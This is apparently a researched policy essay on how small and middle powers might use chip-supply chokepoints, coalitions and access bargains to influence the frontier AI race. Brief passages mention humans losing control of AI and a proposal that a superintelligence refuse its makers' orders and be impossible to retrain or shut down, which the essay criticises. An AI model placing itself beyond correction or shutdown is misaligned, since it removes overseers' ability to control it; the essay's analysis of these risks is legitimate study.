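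The United States closed that gap in October 2023 by restricting shipments of the two older models, on the grounds that they contained American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, relaying Reuters, reports that as a result, Dutch members of parliament asked what was left of their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. In September 2024, a day after the US Commerce Department updated its rules, the Dutch added both models to their own list and copied the American wording.

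| From | Restriction | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | no EUV machines for China | the Dutch, under American pressure |
| September 2023 | licence for the NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines | the Dutch, under American pressure |
| October 2023 | limits on the 1970i and 1980i | the United States alone |
| September 2024 | Dutch licence for the 1970i and 1980i | the Dutch, in American wording |
| April 2025 | Dutch licence for some measuring and inspection equipment | the Dutch |

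Dutch ministers have always given their own reasons for the controls, arguing that advanced chips can go into weapons. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes the policy as country-neutral. NL Times reports that the measures before 2025 were mainly aimed at China and came after American pressure. Both accounts can be true, since a government may share an ally's worry and still act only when the ally insists. The Dutch had more control over the procedure than over the choice of machines. They also kept some flexibility by judging each application separately instead of imposing a general ban, as The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* notes.

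Within days of the first DUV measure, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Mayer Brown (2023) considers the Dutch and Chinese measures potentially related. China retaliated more directly in October 2025, after the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries cut production or warned that they might have to. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

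The controls have slowed Chinese chipmakers but have not stopped them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make chips two or three generations more advanced than Washington intended, but that the process would become less and less economical.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their limits on selling and servicing DUV equipment in China with American ones, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) explains. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American rules directly to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. ASML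 cannot easily escape that claim because it builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. According to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he agreed that sensitive technology should not end up where it could harm Dutch security, but said controls had to be voluntary. His government had formally rejected the bill by mid-November, and a few days later he told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Bakolia, 2026, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). If Congress passes the bill, he will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it, and the Netherlands and the EU will consider countermeasures. The Dutch foreign minister was in Beijing the same week to discuss export restrictions. American lawmakers were considering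 adding the bill to the annual defence legislation due in December.

ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025 and expects about a fifth in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete ban on servicing in China would cut total revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or nearly €5 billion at the 2025 level. A servicing ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers much sooner than a ban on new machines. Two large memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without maintenance from ASML their output of working chips would fall within 12 to 18 months.

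These controls keep machines from China and so help preserve the United States' lead, but they were not meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. To slow frontier AI everywhere, the Dutch would also have to refuse machines and repairs to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Those factories could still run for about a year, and data centres could keep using the chips they already have. The United States would be unlikely to wait that long to respond, given how it treats an ally for wanting to license its own exports.

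### Other chokepoints

South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips. The German company Zeiss supplies the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, and UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* reports that the MATCH Act has also raised concern in Germany. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes that middle powers hope to gain an edge in some part of the AI industry, but questions whether their hope of controlling their own AI is realistic.

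A few small countries have narrower positions in the chip supply chain. IMS Nanofabrication, near Vienna and mostly owned by Intel, makes machines that write the master patterns for EUV printing. The Swiss company VAT makes a large share of the vacuum valves inside chip-making equipment. In northern Norway, The Quartz Corp refines very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, but the ore comes from North Carolina. An owner or supplier in the United States could respond quickly to an Austrian or Norwegian export ban, so these governments can use the products more to argue that they should be consulted than to force concessions.

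Cheap electricity provides even less leverage, because so many places sell it. Norway and Iceland have cold air for cooling and generate almost all their power from water and, in Iceland, underground heat. In 2025, Nscale and Aker announced a data centre near Narvik for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, the site would hold only about 1.5 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply existed worldwide at the end of 2025. A developer turned away from Narvik could build in Sweden, Quebec or Texas instead. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states could be left with lower-value work such as hosting. Rich small states could have the same problem.

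The host government gains leverage once a data centre is full of expensive chips, because it can cut off the power. Doing so without warning would probably scare away other investors. It would be better to write an emergency shutdown into the licence before construction starts, with an agreed list of events that justify one. This would contribute to safety, though it would give Norway no influence over data centres in other countries.

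Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about two trillion dollars and owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the large American technology companies. The fund can vote for outside safety audits at shareholder meetings, but it usually has too few shares to win. Selling its stakes would send a stronger signal, but Norway has been reluctant to do that. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies over their links to Israel.

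### The race that middle powers cannot win

Middle powers acting together might have more leverage than any one of them alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, explains why they might need it. In its model, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, the developer with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The lead eventually gives the developer's government a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military power to defeat everyone else.

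Amadori and colleagues conclude that without an international agreement, such a race ends in one of three ways. One superpower may permanently dominate the world. A superpower that sees itself losing may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can, which would start a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction. Middle powers cannot prevent any of these outcomes alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably find replacements within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to use their weapons, but the threat would not be very credible because nobody could define in advance how much AI progress would justify a nuclear strike.

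The remaining strategy is what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes to be spared. For this to work, the patron must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a war with its rival, and afterwards respect a country that can no longer resist it. Even if each of these were fairly likely, the wager would probably fail. Purely as an illustration, if each had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed about 24 percent of the time.

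The wager is less foolish for a single country than this suggests. A lost war or a loss of control over AI would also kill people in countries that had refused to take sides, and Estonia cannot change the probability of either. It may improve its chance of being treated well afterwards by supporting the United States. But if every middle power reasons this way, nobody tries to stop the race.

The model also depends on AI research speeding itself up without running into other limits. Chips, electricity and slow real-world experiments might hold the leader back, and rivals might copy its methods. Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months on hacking tasks. The superpowers also may not be racing for the goal the model assumes. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* finds that the United States and China are each divided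 internally about what winning would mean. Amadori and colleagues also consider slower progress, but even then they expect middle powers to lose bargaining power as American and Chinese companies automate their economies.

### An agreement to isolate whoever goes ahead

Amadori and colleagues have since designed an agreement by which middle powers would try to stop the race without waiting for the superpowers. Members would accept inspections like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and press all other countries to accept them too. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, members would not have to impose anything, so an early signatory would not face a superpower almost alone.

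The EU and India together would narrowly meet both conditions. Without India, the EU would need several of the most populous developing countries to join it, because it has less than 6 percent of the world's people. The ten small states that signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal have about 2 percent of world output and less than half a percent of world population.

Once in force, the agreement would restrict trade in AI with all non-members. Members would control exports of hardware and software useful for AI, and limit imports of AI services. The penalties would then increase as a country pursued more dangerous research outside the inspection system:

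- tighter export controls
- sanctions on selected people, companies or industries
- broad trade embargoes
- complete economic isolation
- in the most extreme cases, armed force, which members would treat as self-defence

Members would agree in advance which kinds of research trigger which penalty, and all of them would impose it at the same time. A country considering such research would know the penalty beforehand, and it could not retaliate against just one member without the others sharing the damage. As more countries joined, staying out would cost more. Eventually one superpower might join in order to turn the coalition against the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

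The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also require parties to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries that had not joined. However, it needs powerful members from the start, whereas Amadori and colleagues try to explain how weaker countries could bring the powerful ones in.

### Whether enough countries would join

To join an embargo on the United States, governments would have to believe that superintelligence is both possible fairly soon and likely to be disastrous. Few have said so. In September, twenty countries and the European Commission asked for better testing and an institution, which are much milder measures than an embargo. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, governments ranked access to AI above safety. India, which the coalition would almost certainly need, has focused its AI diplomacy on development.

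The Dutch case is discouraging as well. The Netherlands signed the September appeal and controls the product the coalition would need most. But it is, understandably, fighting to keep selling machines to China, and it would lose much more if it had to refuse TSMC too. Countries that hope to build their own frontier models would also have to give up that ambition.

Shallow agreement among the coalition's members would be dangerous. The United States could offer one member lower tariffs, weapons or early access to a model in return for leaving, and the others would have to carry a heavier burden. Penalties for leaving might help, but they would also deter countries from joining. The coalition would hold together best if its governments believed that even a friendly superpower's victory would end their independence. Ministers and parliaments would need a long campaign of briefings before any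 treaty.

### Whether pressure could outweigh the prize

American exports of goods and services equal about 11 percent of the country's output, and only some of them go to likely members. Suppose a total embargo cost the United States 3 percent of its output a year. A president who saw a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would double that output would still expect to gain more than he lost. If he also thought the race might well kill everyone, he would have a reason to stop without any embargo. Pressure would therefore work best on an undecided government, and much less well once that government thought it was about to win.

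Past sanctions support this caution. Since 2022, countries with more than half of the world's output have sanctioned Russia, whose economy is much smaller than America's or China's, and Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine. Pressure through chokepoints has worked better when the demand was small. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that the American defence and car industries need, and within weeks of its toughest measures the United States agreed to suspend a new rule on exports to Chinese companies. But this was a smaller concession than giving up a technology that American negotiators expected to decide the future, because they could bring the rule back a year later.

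Unlike punishment, withholding supplies slows an AI programme even if the government refuses to change its mind. MIRI's governance team argues that a partial coalition could prevent superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers could meet part of that condition if their coalition included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but they do not control the large American cloud companies or the chips those companies already own.

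The coalition would look much stronger if the United States joined. American chip designs and cloud services, combined with Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese manufacturing, would cover everything on MIRI's list. The coalition's controls would then resemble today's export controls against China, except that American companies would have to stop too. So the plan would most plausibly succeed if an American government decided that it wanted to leave the race and needed help stopping China.

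### The danger of coercion and war

Superpowers already pressure small countries for much less. After the Nobel Committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to a Chinese dissident, China froze relations with Norway for six years, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winner. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed foreign companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers. In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, with tariffs because they opposed his claim to Greenland. He withdrew the threat four days later, after the EU began preparing its own tariffs, so a group can sometimes resist pressure that would overwhelm one member.

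The clause on armed force is much harder to defend than the trade measures. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack, however reckless. Israel also claimed self-defence in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it thought would produce material for a weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then moved its weapons programme to secret sites and expanded it. A country whose data centres were under threat might do the same with its AI programme.

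*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that laggards are more likely to attack when they can see how far ahead the leader is. A coalition that collects evidence of dangerous research and declares that research equivalent to an attack would make the leader's advantage more visible and give the weaker superpower a legal excuse to strike. Amadori and colleagues hope that threatening force would make using it unnecessary. That might be true for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, but a coalition of the EU, India and several small states would be threatening a stronger opponent, and much of the EU relies on the United States for its defence.

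### Bargaining for access instead

Some writers instead advise middle powers to make themselves useful to the likely winner. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence but thinks the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. It therefore advises Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU countries to offer their help and demand access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies.

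Small nations could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use the models so widely that cutting off their access would be expensive for the sellers. Access might be enough to keep these nations prosperous, because AI produces little value without factories, skilled people and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. Competition may also force AI companies to sell access cheaply.

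Allies can apply this pressure only if they have a credible alternative to cooperating with the United States. Forethought proposes that they be prepared to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead if the United States withholds its models. Later, they might demand a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke its promises. If bargaining still didn't protect them, Forethought says they should ask for a pause in AI development and insist that any superintelligence be built to refuse orders to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. It concedes that such a refusal would be very hard to verify. For the guarantee to hold, the United States would also have to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing power to a machine.

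The plan does not suit small nations such as Iceland and Costa Rica, which have no chip-making machines to offer China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) examines the milder option of aligning with one superpower. Chatham House considers the United Arab Emirates a valued American partner rather than a vassal, partly because of its investments, but warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change. Norway could afford a similar approach, but a poorer country of the same size could not. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends an approach that more countries could manage, in which middle powers keep their useful partnerships but make sure they can switch suppliers.

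In its early stages, the plan would do little about catastrophic risk, because new data centres and investment would speed up AI development. Forethought itself lists fiercer competition as a possible harm of stronger middle powers, though it also hopes that countries with leverage would press for safer AI. They might, but a government that had just negotiated guaranteed access would be reluctant to annoy its supplier by asking it to slow down.

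### What happened to Fable 5

A country that depends on foreign AI models can lose access to them with little warning, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

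Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the examples it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. This is one side's account of a dispute, and the company had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, American export controls had until then focused on chips and tools.

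The damage was limited because older Claude models stayed available. But existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and software that relied on the model stopped working until its developers switched to another, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that British customers were affected and that the episode raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, which is more than most small countries have invested.

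Helping to test a model may not earn a country lasting access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users still lost access to the model. A data centre in London would not have protected them either, because the order applied to people based on their nationality and bound an American company wherever its computers were. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, which suggests that lawyers expect more such orders.

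Guarantees of access would have to come from the American government as well as the company, and even then a later president could break them. A small country can protect itself better by ensuring that its hospitals, banks and ministries can switch to an open-weight model running on computers inside the country. That model would be somewhat weaker, but nobody abroad could turn it off. This backup would also make it easier for the government to support rules that a frontier developer dislikes.

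### What a small member could do and what it would risk

In a coalition like the one Amadori and colleagues propose, a small state could do most of its work before any sanctions began. That work includes defining which research counts as a breach, what evidence proves it, who decides, and how members will compensate those who lose most. The Netherlands would not agree to stop ASML's sales if Dutch taxpayers alone bore the cost. Five small states could together draft a compensation scheme, with contributions based on national income and payments based on actual losses.

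Small nations, particularly trading centres, can also contribute through customs enforcement. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Without that kind of enforcement, restricted chips would get past a coalition's controls. Countries with cheap power could promise not to host training runs that other members had banned. Each of these steps has some value even if the coalition never reaches its 20 percent threshold, because governments could use the same customs checks and hosting rules under a different agreement.

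Once the sanctions started, the small member would lose trade with the superpower. It could also lose access to American cloud services, payment systems and software updates, which its hospitals and tax office may depend on. In 2025, some judges at the International Criminal Court lost their credit cards and their accounts with American companies because of American sanctions. For Norway, Finland and the Baltic states, the possible loss of American military protection would matter more than all the other losses.

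A small state that takes the danger seriously could limit these risks by accepting only the trade measures and refusing the clause on armed force. It could also sign on the condition that its duties begin only once the EU has joined. Even with both reservations, signing would annoy Washington and Beijing.
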